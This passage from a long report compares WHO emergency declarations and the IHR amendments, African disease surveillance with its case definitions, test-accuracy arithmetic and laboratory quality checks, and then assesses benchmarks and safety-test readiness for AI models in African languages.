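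The Director-General, Margaret Chan, did not declare a PHEIC until 8 August. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (Honigsbaum, 2017) uses internal WHO messages to explain why. In June one of Chan's deputies, Keiji Fukuda, warned her that declaring an international emergency "could be seen as a hostile act" and might make the affected countries less cooperative. Sylvie Briand, who ran the WHO's department for epidemic diseases, wrote that a PHEIC would require recommendations that risked hurting the country without helping public health. She regarded the IHR as "a last resort".

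Honigsbaum gives more weight to how experts thought about Ebola. Earlier outbreaks had stayed in remote areas and died out, and specialists from London and Atlanta expected this one to do the same. Critics had also called Chan an alarmist. Other accounts blame budget cuts and weak leadership. These explanations can all be true. But the WHO knew about the outbreak for almost five months before it declared a PHEIC, so a failure to report does not fully explain the delay. By January 2016 the epidemic had caused 28,602 known or suspected cases and 11,301 deaths, though nobody can say how many lives an earlier PHEIC would have saved.

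Briand was right to expect harmful restrictions. The WHO advised against general travel bans, but *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2016) found that 58 of 187 countries had exceeded or disregarded its advice by spring 2015. Forty-three barred foreigners who had recently been in the worst-affected countries. The other 15 imposed conditions such as quarantine or a medical certificate, although a certificate proves little when the disease can take three weeks to appear. The data came from websites and emails to embassies, so some entries may be wrong. Rhymer and Speare found no clear penalty for ignoring the WHO's advice.

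Poorer countries also imposed entry bans. Of the 43 countries with bans, 18 were in the WHO's African region, including South Africa and Botswana, and only one was in its European region.

### Omicron and the price of reporting

Six years later, South Africa and Botswana faced travel bans. In November 2021 scientists in both countries found an unusual variant of the COVID-19 virus, and South Africa reported it to the WHO on 24 November. The United Kingdom announced restrictions on travellers from six southern African countries the next day. The United States and the European Union announced their own on 26 November, the day the WHO named the variant Omicron. Dutch health authorities later found Omicron in a sample taken on 19 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

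COVID-19 was already a PHEIC when Omicron appeared, so the variant tested the duty to keep sharing information about a known emergency rather than the four questions in Annex 2. South Africa fulfilled that duty. Omicron also tested whether other countries would refrain from punishing it for doing so, and the South African foreign ministry complained that the travel bans punished the country for being good at sequencing viruses. A government that imposed a ban could reply that nobody yet knew how dangerous Omicron was and that even a short delay would give hospitals time to prepare. Even if that was reasonable, southern Africa bore much of the harm from a precaution taken for the benefit of others.

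A simple model shows why this is a problem. Suppose that a government discovers an outbreak that the rest of the world does not know about. If it reports the outbreak, it loses *C* in trade and tourism but gains outside help worth *H*. If it stays silent, there is a probability *p* that the news gets out anyway. It then loses *C* all the same, plus a further amount *D* because nobody trusts it any more. Reporting is the better choice for the government when

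*H* + *pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*

The right-hand side is the loss the government can expect to avoid by staying silent. The calculation leaves out the lives that an early warning saves in other countries, unless the government chooses to care about them.

The model leaves out a great deal, including the many officials who report because they think it is right, but it helps explain what the 2005 rules changed. By allowing the WHO to use unofficial sources, they increased *p*, the chance that an outbreak would come to light even if the country kept silent. *p* was also high for Omicron, because laboratories in several places were sequencing the virus and somebody else would soon have reported it. The rules did much less to reduce *C*. Under Article 43, a country that goes beyond the WHO's advice and seriously disrupts travel must explain its reasons to the WHO, but it owes the reporting country no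 compensation.

An AI company that finds a dangerous error in its own model faces a similar choice, except that it risks losing customers rather than tourists. If only the company can see its users' conversations, *p* may be low.

### Did capacity reviews predict who would cope with COVID-19?

The IHR also require every country to maintain core capacities, such as surveillance, laboratories and trained staff. Governments grade themselves each year and send the results to the WHO. Since governments have a reason to grade themselves generously, the WHO introduced voluntary joint external evaluations in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic. In these evaluations, foreign and local experts score a country from 1 to 5 on each of several dozen indicators.

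The scores were poor predictors of how countries fared against COVID-19. In 2020 Haider and colleagues found that countries' scores in the external evaluations did not correlate with how quickly they detected the disease or how many people died. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022 and found no meaningful link between the standard measures of preparedness and infection or fatality rates. Countries whose people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections.

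The comparison is less damning than it looks, because countries with good laboratories find more of their cases and deaths, and rich countries have older populations, who were more likely to die. Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for both in 2023 and found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index, a separate ranking, had fewer excess deaths than expected. However, some of the researchers had helped to create the index. The index had ranked the United States and the United Kingdom first and second in 2019, and both later had heavy death tolls.

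The reviews are still useful for identifying a missing laboratory or an untrained workforce, but they cannot show whether leaders will use what they have. The 7-1-7 target partly avoids this problem because it measures how fast a country acted in a real outbreak. A review of AI safety institutes could make the same mistake if it counted staff, computers and test suites without checking how soon anyone had caught a dangerous error.

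### The 2024 amendments

After COVID-19, countries agreed on amendments to the Regulations, which took effect in September 2025. The United States rejected them. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows the new wording beside the old.

| Part of the IHR | What changed |
|---|---|
| Articles 1 and 12 | The Director-General can declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above a PHEIC |
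| Article 4 | Each country must have a national authority to coordinate its work under the IHR |
| Article 8 | A government "should", no longer merely "may", consult the WHO about unclear events |
| Article 10 | If a country refuses the WHO's help and the risk is great enough, the WHO "should" tell other countries what it knows; previously it "may" have done so |
| Article 44 bis | A new mechanism will help to find money for core capacities, especially in developing countries |
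| Article 54 bis | A new committee of all member countries will promote compliance |
| Annex 2 | Clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause are now named among the events that officials must assess |

The new financing mechanism could make it easier for poorer countries to detect outbreaks, if donors contribute. The amendments do little to protect countries from the harm that reporting can bring. The compliance committee must be "non-punitive", and a country hurt by travel restrictions gains only a promise that its talks with the country that imposed them will stay confidential. The amendments also add a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, but the WHO's hesitation in 2014 suggests that a lower level was needed, which officials could use without making a country look like a danger to the world.

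### Faster alarms since then

The WHO declared mpox a PHEIC in 2022 and again in 2024. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded that the virus had circulated in poor African communities for more than 50 years while the world neglected it. Even after the first PHEIC, wealthy countries had vaccines, but the Democratic Republic of the Congo, at the centre of the epidemic, had none. Els Torreele, who wrote the panel's report, said there were clear signs of a new variant in 2023, but "nobody was really listening until August 2024".

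The WHO moved much faster in 2026, when Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus broke out in Ituri, in the north-east of the same country. The WHO's *Bundibugyo virus disease PHEIC* gives the dates of the first alert and the laboratory result.

| | West Africa | Ituri |
|---|---|---|
| WHO alerted | 13 March 2014 | 5 May 2026 |
| Virus identified | By 21 March 2014 | By 14 May 2026 |
| PHEIC declared | 8 August 2014 | 17 May 2026 |
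| Days from alert to PHEIC | 148 | 12 |

The Director-General acted before the Emergency Committee met. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), he cited two confirmed cases in Uganda's capital, the lack of any approved vaccine or treatment, and signs that the outbreak was much larger than the official count. He thanked both governments for their frankness and told other countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade.

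Uganda brought its outbreak under control and had found no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). In the Democratic Republic of the Congo the epidemic kept growing. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, about half as many deaths as in the whole West African epidemic. WHO calls rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response, and a quick declaration could not reduce the insecurity or make up for the lack of a vaccine.

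The alarm also came later in the outbreak than the 12 days suggest. When the Director-General declared the PHEIC, Ituri already had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, so the virus had probably been spreading for some time before anyone alerted the WHO. Six months later, health workers were still finding many patients too late. Of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks to 17 November, 452 were outside treatment centres.

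## How did African countries make their disease reports comparable?

A doctor in Kampala can make little use of a count of 246 suspected Ebola cases in Ituri unless both places use the same definition of a suspected case. Nearly all African countries take their definitions from Integrated Disease Surveillance and Response (IDSR), a common system that the WHO's African region adopted in 1998.

Before integrating their disease surveillance, most African countries ran separate programmes for malaria, tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and vaccine-preventable diseases (Mremi, George and colleagues, 2021, *Twenty years of integrated disease surveillance and response in Sub-Saharan Africa*). In the 1990s, cholera, measles, meningitis and haemorrhagic fevers caused severe outbreaks and spread across borders. The affected governments met the WHO in Burkina Faso in October 1996 to plan a better response. The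 WHO's regional office began by training district staff to deal with four diseases (*Planning an integrated disease surveillance and response system*). In September 1998, the region's governments met in Zimbabwe and adopted the wider strategy of integrated disease surveillance and response, which 44 of the region's 47 countries have used.

The WHO Regional Office for Africa writes generic guidelines, which each country adapts. It published them in 2002 and revised them in 2010 and 2019. The 2019 revision followed the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which showed that many countries had not fully implemented the International Health Regulations, according to the office's *Integrated Disease Surveillance and Response Training Course* (2019).

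### From the clinic to the ministry

Each country chooses a list of priority diseases. According to OppiaMobile's training text *Priority diseases for IDSR*, a disease qualifies if it could cause epidemics, if health authorities aim to eliminate it, if it causes a great deal of illness and death, or if health services can control it effectively. These criteria are broad enough that the list in the Uganda Ministry of Health's edition of the guidelines (2021) includes epilepsy, diabetes and road injuries as well as cholera and Ebola. Mremi and colleagues warn that long lists are hard to manage in countries with few laboratories and few people trained to analyse data.

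Health workers write each case in their facility's register, and every week the facility sends its totals to higher levels of the health system. *Timeliness and completeness of weekly surveillance data reporting on epidemic prone diseases* (Nansikombi, Kwesiga and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ugandan facilities send these figures by mobile phone to a database, which officials use to compile district, regional and national totals. Facilities must immediately report diseases that can spread quickly, such as cholera. The forms are standard too. The Sierra Leone Ministry of Health and Sanitation's *Technical Guidelines for Integrated Disease Surveillance and Response in Sierra Leone* (2020) include separate investigation forms for cholera, measles, yellow fever and more than a dozen other conditions.

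Officials use thresholds to decide when to act on the numbers. One suspected case of cholera is enough for an alert, which means reporting the patient and collecting a sample. One laboratory-confirmed case is enough to declare an epidemic, according to *Cholera public health surveillance in the Republic of Cameroon*. Officials cannot treat common diseases this way, because there are always some cases. Ugandan facilities must therefore also report any disease that exceeds a set level, appears somewhere new or follows an unusual pattern, which they can do only if somebody has recorded the usual pattern.

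### Late reports and hidden gaps

Evaluators of IDSR mostly measure completeness, the share of expected reports that arrive, and timeliness, the share that arrive by the deadline. The standard for both is 80%, according to *Timeliness and completeness of monthly disease surveillance data reporting, Uganda, 2020-2021*. Mremi and colleagues report that 68% of the countries in the region had reached it by the end of 2017.

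Reports have often arrived late. In Cameroon in 2010, regional offices sent the capital 95% of the required reports, but none arrived on time. In 2012, 78% arrived on time. In Malawi, average completeness was 73% between October 2014 and September 2016, and very few districts sent 80% of their monthly reports on time, according to *Integrated Disease Surveillance and Response (IDSR) in Malawi*. Sierra Leone did much better after it became the first African country to introduce electronic reporting in all its public health facilities. In December 2019, 96% of facilities sent their weekly reports, though this figure comes from the ministry that runs the system.

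High completeness can also hide missing data. An office can send its form every week even if some of its clinics have not sent theirs, and the national total will then be too low without looking incomplete. In North Kivu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, health zones and provincial offices sent 100% of their reports, but some of the clinics below them had not reported. *Assessment of the integrated disease surveillance and response system implementation* attributes this to government instructions that concentrated on the higher levels. *Preparedness of the Ghana Health Service for field epidemiology and applied biostatistics* reports a similar gap in northern Ghana between 2011 and 2013, when completeness was 94% at regional level but only 76–78% in the districts.

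The entries may also be wrong. Mremi and colleagues cite studies from five countries in which health workers failed to record patients properly, sometimes leaving out the diagnosis or writing down the wrong one. Facilities in Ghana, Tanzania and Zambia lacked copies of the standard case definitions. People who never visit a clinic do not appear in the registers, and in several countries the share of people who seek care at conventional facilities ranged from 40% to 87%. Mremi and colleagues also found very little evidence that making more use of these routine data helps detect outbreaks earlier. IDSR has given African countries a common way to count, but the counts remain uneven and progress is still slow in some places. *Assessing the implementation of the disease surveillance and response strategy in Togo* found in 2026 that Togo had only partly implemented most of the system's functions.

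### Who counts as an Ebola case?

A case definition, the agreed criteria for counting a case, usually has three levels of certainty. Uganda's guidelines define these levels as follows for use during an outbreak of Ebola or the related Marburg virus.

| Level | Who counts |
|---|---|
| Suspected | Anyone with a sudden high fever who has had contact with a case or with a sick or dead animal; anyone with a sudden high fever and at least three of ten symptoms, such as headache, vomiting, aching muscles and hiccups; anyone with unexplained bleeding; any sudden, unexplained death |
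| Probable | A suspected case whom a clinician has evaluated; or a suspected case who died before anyone could take a sample and who had a link to a confirmed case |
| Confirmed | A suspected or probable case with a positive laboratory test for the virus or for antibodies against it |

Suppose a market trader suddenly develops a high fever, a headache, aching muscles and vomiting. She is a suspected case, although malaria could cause these symptoms. Once a clinician has evaluated her, she becomes a probable case. If a laboratory finds the virus in her blood, she becomes a confirmed case. If it does not, officials reclassify her as a "non-case". If she dies and her family buries her before anyone takes a sample, she remains a probable case as long as she had a link to a confirmed case.

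The definition for suspected cases is broad because health workers use it to decide whom to isolate and test. A missed patient may infect a whole family, which is worse than testing someone unnecessarily and worrying them for some days. The laboratory criteria for confirmed cases are narrow because officials use these cases to declare epidemics and decide where to send vaccines.

Outside an outbreak, Uganda uses a narrower definition of a suspected case. The patient must have a fever that does not respond to the usual treatments and at least one sign of bleeding, such as bloody diarrhoea. This keeps clinics from reporting every fever as Ebola, but it would miss many real cases at the start of an outbreak. According to the guidelines, most patients in an outbreak may not bleed. In January 2014, a Guinean health post reported patients with severe diarrhoea, who would not have met Uganda's definition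 unless they were also bleeding.

The cholera definition also widens once officials have declared an outbreak. Before then, a patient with watery diarrhoea counts as a suspected case only if they are at least two years old and are severely dehydrated or have died. Afterwards, anyone with acute watery diarrhoea counts. The number of suspected cases would therefore rise after the declaration even if the number of sick people stayed the same.

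### Definitions for people without medical training

Village health workers, teachers and traditional healers often see sick people before clinic staff do, so Uganda's guidelines include a second, simpler set of definitions for them to use.

| Disease | Definition in health facilities | Definition in the community |
|---|---|---|
| Measles | Fever and a generalised rash of a specified type, with a cough, runny nose or red eyes; or any patient in whom a clinician suspects measles | "Any person with fever and rash" |
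| Cholera | Acute watery diarrhoea with severe dehydration or death, at age two or over | Lots of watery diarrhoea, at age two or over |
| Meningitis | Sudden fever above 38.5 °C with a stiff neck or related signs | Fever and a stiff neck |

The community definitions pick up more people who do not have the disease, since many infections cause a fever and a rash. But they require no thermometer and are easier to translate. The guidelines give them in everyday English, with phrases such as "runny stomach", and recommend pictures and games for training people who cannot read. Health workers still have to explain them in Luganda, Acholi or whatever language their neighbours speak, and a poor translation, like the Tigrinya one that translated smallpox as syphilis, could lead people to count different things.

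The community list also has an entry for unusual events, which people can report without naming a disease. These include two people in the same household or workplace falling severely ill in a similar way within a week, many children missing school with the same illness, and any event that causes public anxiety. What counts as unusual differs from place to place, so under the guidelines, health officials should define it locally. This makes the reports somewhat less comparable, but it helps the system catch problems that nobody has defined yet.

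### Why most positive results can be wrong

Laboratory confirmation matters most when a disease is rare. Suppose a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%, so it detects 95% of people with the disease and clears 95% of people without it. Health workers use it on 10,000 people, of whom 100, or 1%, have the disease.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 95 | 495 | 590 |
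| Negative | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 positive results, or about 16%, are correct. The test wrongly identifies only 5% of healthy people as sick, but there are so many healthy people that these false positives far outnumber the people who are sick. If 30% of those tested had the disease, as might happen among patients during an outbreak, about 89% of positive results would be correct. This is one reason to use a broad definition during an outbreak and a narrower one in ordinary times.

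With *p* for the true rate of disease, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity, the apparent rate *a*, which is the share of people who test positive, is

*a* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

The first term is the true cases that the test catches, and the second is the false alarms. In the example, *a* is 5.9%, almost six times the true rate. Anyone who knows *Se* and *Sp* can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

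*p* = (*a* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Here that gives (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01, or 1%. The correction fails if *Se* and *Sp* add up to 1, because sick and healthy people are then equally likely to test positive, so the results contain no information about who is ill.

Countries need comparable tests as well as comparable forms. If a neighbouring country also had a true rate of 1% but used a test with a specificity of 99%, the same arithmetic would give an apparent rate of 1.9%, and the first country would seem to have three times as much disease.

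A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If a laboratory retests the 590 people with a test that has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, about 95 will test positive again, and about 90 of those will have the disease. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. However, two steps miss more cases than one. The first test missed five of the 100 sick people and the second misses about five more, so the initial definition has to be broad enough to allow for these losses.

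### Who confirms a case?

Uganda divides the laboratory work between levels of its health system.

| Level | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Health facility | Collect, package and send samples |
| District | Help with storage and transport; pass results back to the facilities |
| National reference laboratories | Confirm cases; carry out specialised tests |
| WHO | Coordinate support from international reference laboratories |

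A reference laboratory confirms other laboratories' results and sets the standard for them. Yellow fever testing requires that expertise because antibody tests can also react to related viruses. Uganda's definition of a confirmed case therefore requires the laboratory to rule out at least dengue and West Nile virus. Uganda sends every suspected Guinea worm to the CDC in the United States, and it counts a case of H5N1 bird flu as confirmed only if the WHO accepts the laboratory's results for that test.

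Samples can spoil or get lost on the way to a laboratory, and long journeys delay results. Archer, Lee and colleagues, in *Early Outbreak Detection and Control, and Prepandemic Preparedness*, compare 12 Ebola outbreaks detected between 2013 and 2022. Nine were confirmed within 33 days, and none of those reached 150 cases. The outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020 took 93 days to confirm and caused 3,470 cases. The West African epidemic, by far the largest, took 110 days by their count. Slow confirmation probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because weak health services and armed conflict can both delay a diagnosis and help a virus to spread. Jean Louis, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Outbreak Detection in Africa to Achieve the 7-1-7 Global Framework*, recommend better transport for samples and more machines that can test for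 Ebola or mpox close to where patients live. However, somebody then has to check that results are right at more sites.

### How often are the laboratories right?

External quality assessment means sending laboratories samples for which the correct results are already known. The WHO began such a programme for Africa in 2002, with South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases (NICD) in Johannesburg as technical coordinator. *External quality assessment of national public health laboratories in Africa, 2002-2009* (Frean, Perovic and colleagues, 2012) describes how it worked.

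Staff at the NICD made imitation stool, pus and spinal fluid, added known bacteria and sent the samples out by courier. They also supplied microscope slides for malaria and tuberculosis. Each set came with an invented patient's story and forms in English and French, and usually also in Portuguese. Expert laboratories received the same samples without being told the answers, and the organisers used their consensus to decide how to mark the other laboratories' answers. For most diseases, the mark depended on how much a mistake could affect a patient. The best answer earned 4 points, a mistake that would hardly affect a patient earned 3, one that could lead to a minor error in diagnosis or treatment earned 1, and one that could lead to a major error earned 0. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as acceptable. Nigatu and colleagues rated translation errors in a similar way.

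The programme grew from 39 laboratories in 30 countries to 78 in 48.

| Task, 2002–2009 | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|
| Finding tuberculosis bacteria under a microscope | 87% |
| Identifying the species of malaria parasite | 82% |
| Microscopy for plague | 73% |
| Identifying bacteria that cause meningitis | 69% |
| Identifying bacteria that cause gut infections | 65% |
| Counting malaria parasites | 51% |
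| Reporting which antibiotics work against pneumococci, a cause of meningitis | 25% |

Laboratories did better at familiar tasks. They were good at recognising the most common malaria parasite in Africa, but gave acceptable answers for only 58% of samples with other blood parasites. They also missed tuberculosis more often when they had to stain the slides themselves than when the slides arrived already stained, so some errors came from preparing the slides.

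Everyday results may have been worse. Most participants were national laboratories or major hospitals, they knew they were being tested, and between 7% and 37% of them did not return results for a given set. Replies took an average of 25.9 days, but this includes international delivery and paperwork, so it does not show how long a patient would wait.

A newer programme, EQuAfrica, tests whether laboratories can identify bacteria and determine which antibiotics still work against them. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, provides strategic leadership. The African Society for Laboratory Medicine manages the programme with technical partners including the NICD in South Africa, the Institut Pasteur de Dakar in Senegal and Amref Health Africa in Kenya. Five to ten referee laboratories in those three countries check every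 sample, and at least 80% of them must agree on an answer before the organisers mark other laboratories on it.

Perovic, van der Puije and colleagues (2026), in *Laboratory performance of antimicrobial susceptibility testing for GLASS pathogens*, analysed eight rounds between 2021 and 2025, with 340 laboratories from 14 countries. Overall, about 71% of identifications were acceptable, ranging from 58% to 85% across rounds. About 65% of antibiotic test results were acceptable, ranging from 56% to 76%. The paper's summary gives higher figures, 83% and 73%, which seem to be average marks rather than shares of acceptable answers.

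The detailed results show no steady improvement over time, although the summary also mentions improvement. Both shares peaked in the fourth round, the only round in which identification passed the programme's 80% target. That round reused bacteria from earlier rounds, and Perovic and colleagues suggest that laboratories did better because they had seen similar samples before. Scores fell when the bacteria changed. Laboratories that took part in five or more rounds were much less likely to misidentify bacteria than those that took part in one, but well-run laboratories may have been more likely to stay in the programme.

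The two programmes tested different laboratories on different tasks, so their pass rates cannot show whether African laboratories have improved since 2009. The people who ran the programmes also evaluated them, although they reported many poor results. Regular testing has at least shown which tasks need work. *The WHO AFRO external quality assessment programme (EQAP)* (Boeras, Peeling and colleagues, 2016) argues that such testing should be a permanent part of laboratory networks, as it already is in those for polio, measles, yellow fever and rubella.

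Pass rates are still not precise enough to correct a national count. They combine missed infections, false alarms and other mistakes, but the formula needs separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. When a disease is rare, small errors in those figures can also change the result greatly. In the earlier example, using a specificity of 94% instead of 95% would lower the estimated rate of disease from 1% to slightly below zero, which is impossible. Measuring a specificity of about 95% to within half a percentage point takes roughly 7,300 samples that are known to be negative, while EQuAfrica sends each laboratory five samples a round.

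## Which African languages can AI systems be tested in today?

Evaluators can run a broad set of tests on an AI system in only about 15 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. In several dozen others, they can test one or two abilities, usually translation. Most of the rest appear in no general test suite.

People need text in a language to train a model on it or write a test for it. Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. Only 0.057% of those pages, or fewer than six in every 10,000, are in an African language, according to *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), from the Data Science for Social Impact laboratory at the University of Pretoria. The archive's automatic labels cover just 28 African languages and are sometimes wrong. If a Hausa page is labelled "Arabic", a search for Hausa will miss it.

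The laboratory has gathered 18.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 256 languages from this archive and other collections. Afrikaans and Swahili make up about half of these, while 173 languages have fewer than a million tokens each. *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) traces the shortage of text partly to government policy. Nigeria recognises only three of its 512 indigenous languages at regional level, and major newspapers and government publications across the continent appear mainly in English, French or Portuguese. People write more freely on social media, but they often lack keyboards and spell checkers for their own languages, so many code-switch (mix two languages in one utterance).

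### What is in the general test suites?

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) combines tests built by other researchers with one new test. It covers 64 African languages, with 15 tasks from 22 datasets. The table shows some of them.

| Task and dataset | What the model must do | African languages | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (FLORES-200) | Translate a sentence from English | 57 | English Wikipedia |
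| Topic (SIB-200) | Say what a sentence is about, such as health | 53 | FLORES-200 |
| Reading (BELEBELE) | Answer a multiple-choice question about a passage | 29 | FLORES-200 |
| Mathematics (AfriMGSM) | Solve a primary school problem | 17 | An English test |
| General knowledge (AfriMMLU) | Choose one of four answers | 16 | An English test |
| Hate speech (AfriHate) | Label a post as hateful, abusive or neutral | 15 | Twitter |

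In one mathematics problem, Ryan plants two flowers a day for 15 days, and five of them do not grow. When the evaluators asked in Yoruba how many flowers he had, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 30 instead of 25. It answered correctly after seeing eight worked examples, so its first answer understated its ability.

The hate speech task is the closest to what detectors would do under the 2025 proposal. GPT-4o scored 63.5 out of 100, and 69.3 when given five examples. One Yoruba post insulted the Igbo people as a group, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled it abuse rather than hate, apparently because the model focused on the insulting word and overlooked the target.

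AfroBench drew its languages from existing datasets, and 60% of the languages appear in fewer than five datasets. Running the full collection cost about 2,500 dollars on GPT-4o and about the same again on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which matters to anyone who wants to test every new version of a model. A cheaper version, AfroBench-Lite, has all seven of its tasks in each of 14 languages, which Ojo and colleagues chose because they differ in structure and in how much text they have: Swahili, Kinyarwanda, Hausa, Amharic, Xhosa, Shona, Zulu, Igbo, Yoruba, Southern Sotho, Lingala, Oromo, Luganda and Wolof.

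Sahara, a test suite that Adebara and colleagues built from public datasets, covers 517 languages, 16 tasks and 30 datasets. Only one task, identifying the language of a text, covers all 517 languages, and GPT-4o identified the language correctly about 21% of the time. Sahara tests translation in only 29 languages, reading in 25 and sentiment in three.

AfroBench and Sahara both include IrokoBench, a 2024 suite of three datasets covering mathematics, general knowledge and whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4o scored 49.8% on the mathematics problems in AfroBench but only 17.0% in Sahara. The two teams gave the model different instructions, and Sahara used a sample of 600 questions. AfroBench also reported the best result from several wordings of each request, which raises the models' scores. Someone who compared a score from one collection with a later score from the other could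 easily mistake a change of method for a change in the model.

Small samples make it even harder to spot a real decline. SIB-200 has 204 test sentences in each language, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. A fall of three or four points between two versions of a model could be due to chance.

The IrokoBench datasets are translations of English tests. This gives every language the same questions, which makes scores easier to compare, but the questions may have little to do with its speakers' lives. *LAG-MMLU* (2025), which includes a test in Giriama, a language of the Kenyan coast, cites questions about American laws and customs as an example. For *Afri-MCQA* (2026), native speakers of 15 African languages wrote questions about their own cultures. Models whose weights anyone can download did considerably worse on these questions than on IrokoBench's general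 knowledge test, even when both tests were in English. The pictures in the new questions may explain part of the difference, but a good score on a translated test still seems to be weak evidence that a model knows much about Africa.

### Mistakes in the answer key

FLORES-200 matters more than any other dataset in the table because two of the others are built on it. It contains sentences from English Wikipedia that hired translators put into some 200 languages. In the first edition, which covered 101 languages, reviewers checked a fifth of the sentences and accepted translations that scored at least 90 out of 100.

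Native speakers later reviewed the FLORES dataset's text in four African languages for *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024). Developers use the first part of the dataset while building a system and the second part to score it.

| Language | Sentences corrected, development part | Sentences corrected, scoring part |
|---|---|---|
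| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% |
| Zulu | 19.1% | 22.3% |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Tsonga | – | 8.2% |

The Hausa version translated the name of the American organisation Planned Parenthood as words meaning "planned parents". A Northern Sotho sentence about a Caesarean birth implied that the baby, Nadia, was the one having the operation. Much of the Hausa text was incoherent, and some of its odd word choices matched those of Google Translate, so Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect a machine produced it.

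The 63.4% figure applies to the part that developers do not use for final scores. The reviewers corrected far fewer Hausa sentences in the part used for final scores, although those sentences needed heavier changes. The difference in how many sentences they corrected is so large that they may not have been equally strict with both parts.

A bad reference translation can lower a good model's score. Translation scores usually measure how closely the model's words and letters match the reference, so a model that correctly leaves "Planned Parenthood" untranslated scores lower. SIB-200 and BELEBELE reuse the same sentences, so a model may have to identify the topic of a sentence that makes no sense, or answer questions about it. Researchers still rely on the dataset; *AfriqueLLM* (2026), for example, used it to score translation into 24 African languages.

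### Which languages are ready for safety tests?

All these suites mainly measure ability. Safety tests need separate prompts, and Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) propose which languages to write them in first, and in what order, in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*. They wrote the report for Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, with a grant through MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks.

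They compared languages by four criteria:

1. How much text there is, measured by the language's presence in FineWeb-2, a large collection of web pages.
2. How well Google's Gemini translates into the language from English or French, measured on FLORES-200.
3. How many people speak it.
4. Whether people speak it in at least one country with a national AI policy.

| Category | Number | Languages |
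|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Afrikaans, Amharic, Egyptian Arabic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Pidgin, Northern Sotho, Nyanja, Shona, Somali, Southern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Bemba, Rundi, Swati, Tsonga, Tswana, Tumbuka, Tunisian Arabic, Twi, West Central Oromo, Xhosa |
| Emerging | 33 | Including Tigrinya, Wolof, Lingala, Luganda, Kikuyu, Ewe and Bambara |
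| Foundational support needed | All others | Including Tigré and Wolaytta |

The first two categories contain 25 languages. The figure in the 2025 proposal was also 25 or more, but Azime and colleagues do not refer to that proposal.

The report places every language outside FLORES-200 in the last category, except Nigerian Pidgin, which it exempts because so many people speak it. More than 1,900 languages were therefore excluded before the four criteria were applied. The report gives no weights for the criteria, so another team could not reproduce the order exactly. Some entries look odd. Twi is rated "mostly ready" and Akan "emerging", although Twi is a variety of Akan. Kanuri and Tamasheq each count twice because people write them in two scripts.

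The AI policy criterion is hard to justify as a property of a language. Azime and colleagues treat a policy as a sign that a government might oversee AI and invest in local skills, which would help somebody act on a bad test result. But only 12 of Africa's 54 countries had a policy when the team checked. Somalia is not among them, so Somali presumably qualifies through Ethiopia. An Ethiopian policy offers little protection to someone in Mogadishu. Luganda, spoken mainly in Uganda, does not meet the criterion, even though it is one of the 14 languages in AfroBench-Lite.

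The case for considering how well models translate is stronger. If a model barely understands a language, a safety test in that language may measure only the lack of understanding. Researchers also often make safety tests by machine-translating English ones, which works badly where translation is poor. But this criterion ranks languages lower because AI systems make more mistakes in them. Tigrinya, the language in which Google Translate turned antibiotics into insecticide, is classed only as "emerging". Azime and colleagues themselves warn that safety problems can go undiscovered in languages with low translation scores.

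High readiness does not guarantee good performance either. In one experiment, they gave GPT-4o requests in many languages and used software to check whether it replied in the same language. The model did well in Swahili but often failed or switched to English in Sotho, Swati and Oromo, all of which they class as fully or mostly ready. The software may have misidentified the language of some replies.

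The list is most useful as a guide to where researchers could build safety tests quickly. A funder who read it as a ranking of need would send money away from some of the people most exposed to errors. Districts without a laboratory still report suspected cases of disease, and speakers of Tigrinya or Wolof could likewise report AI failures before their languages have a finished test suite. Some teams are also working on languages outside the 58. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes a planned test of translation systems and language models in Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two languages of Namibia and Angola.

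### How far behind English are the models?

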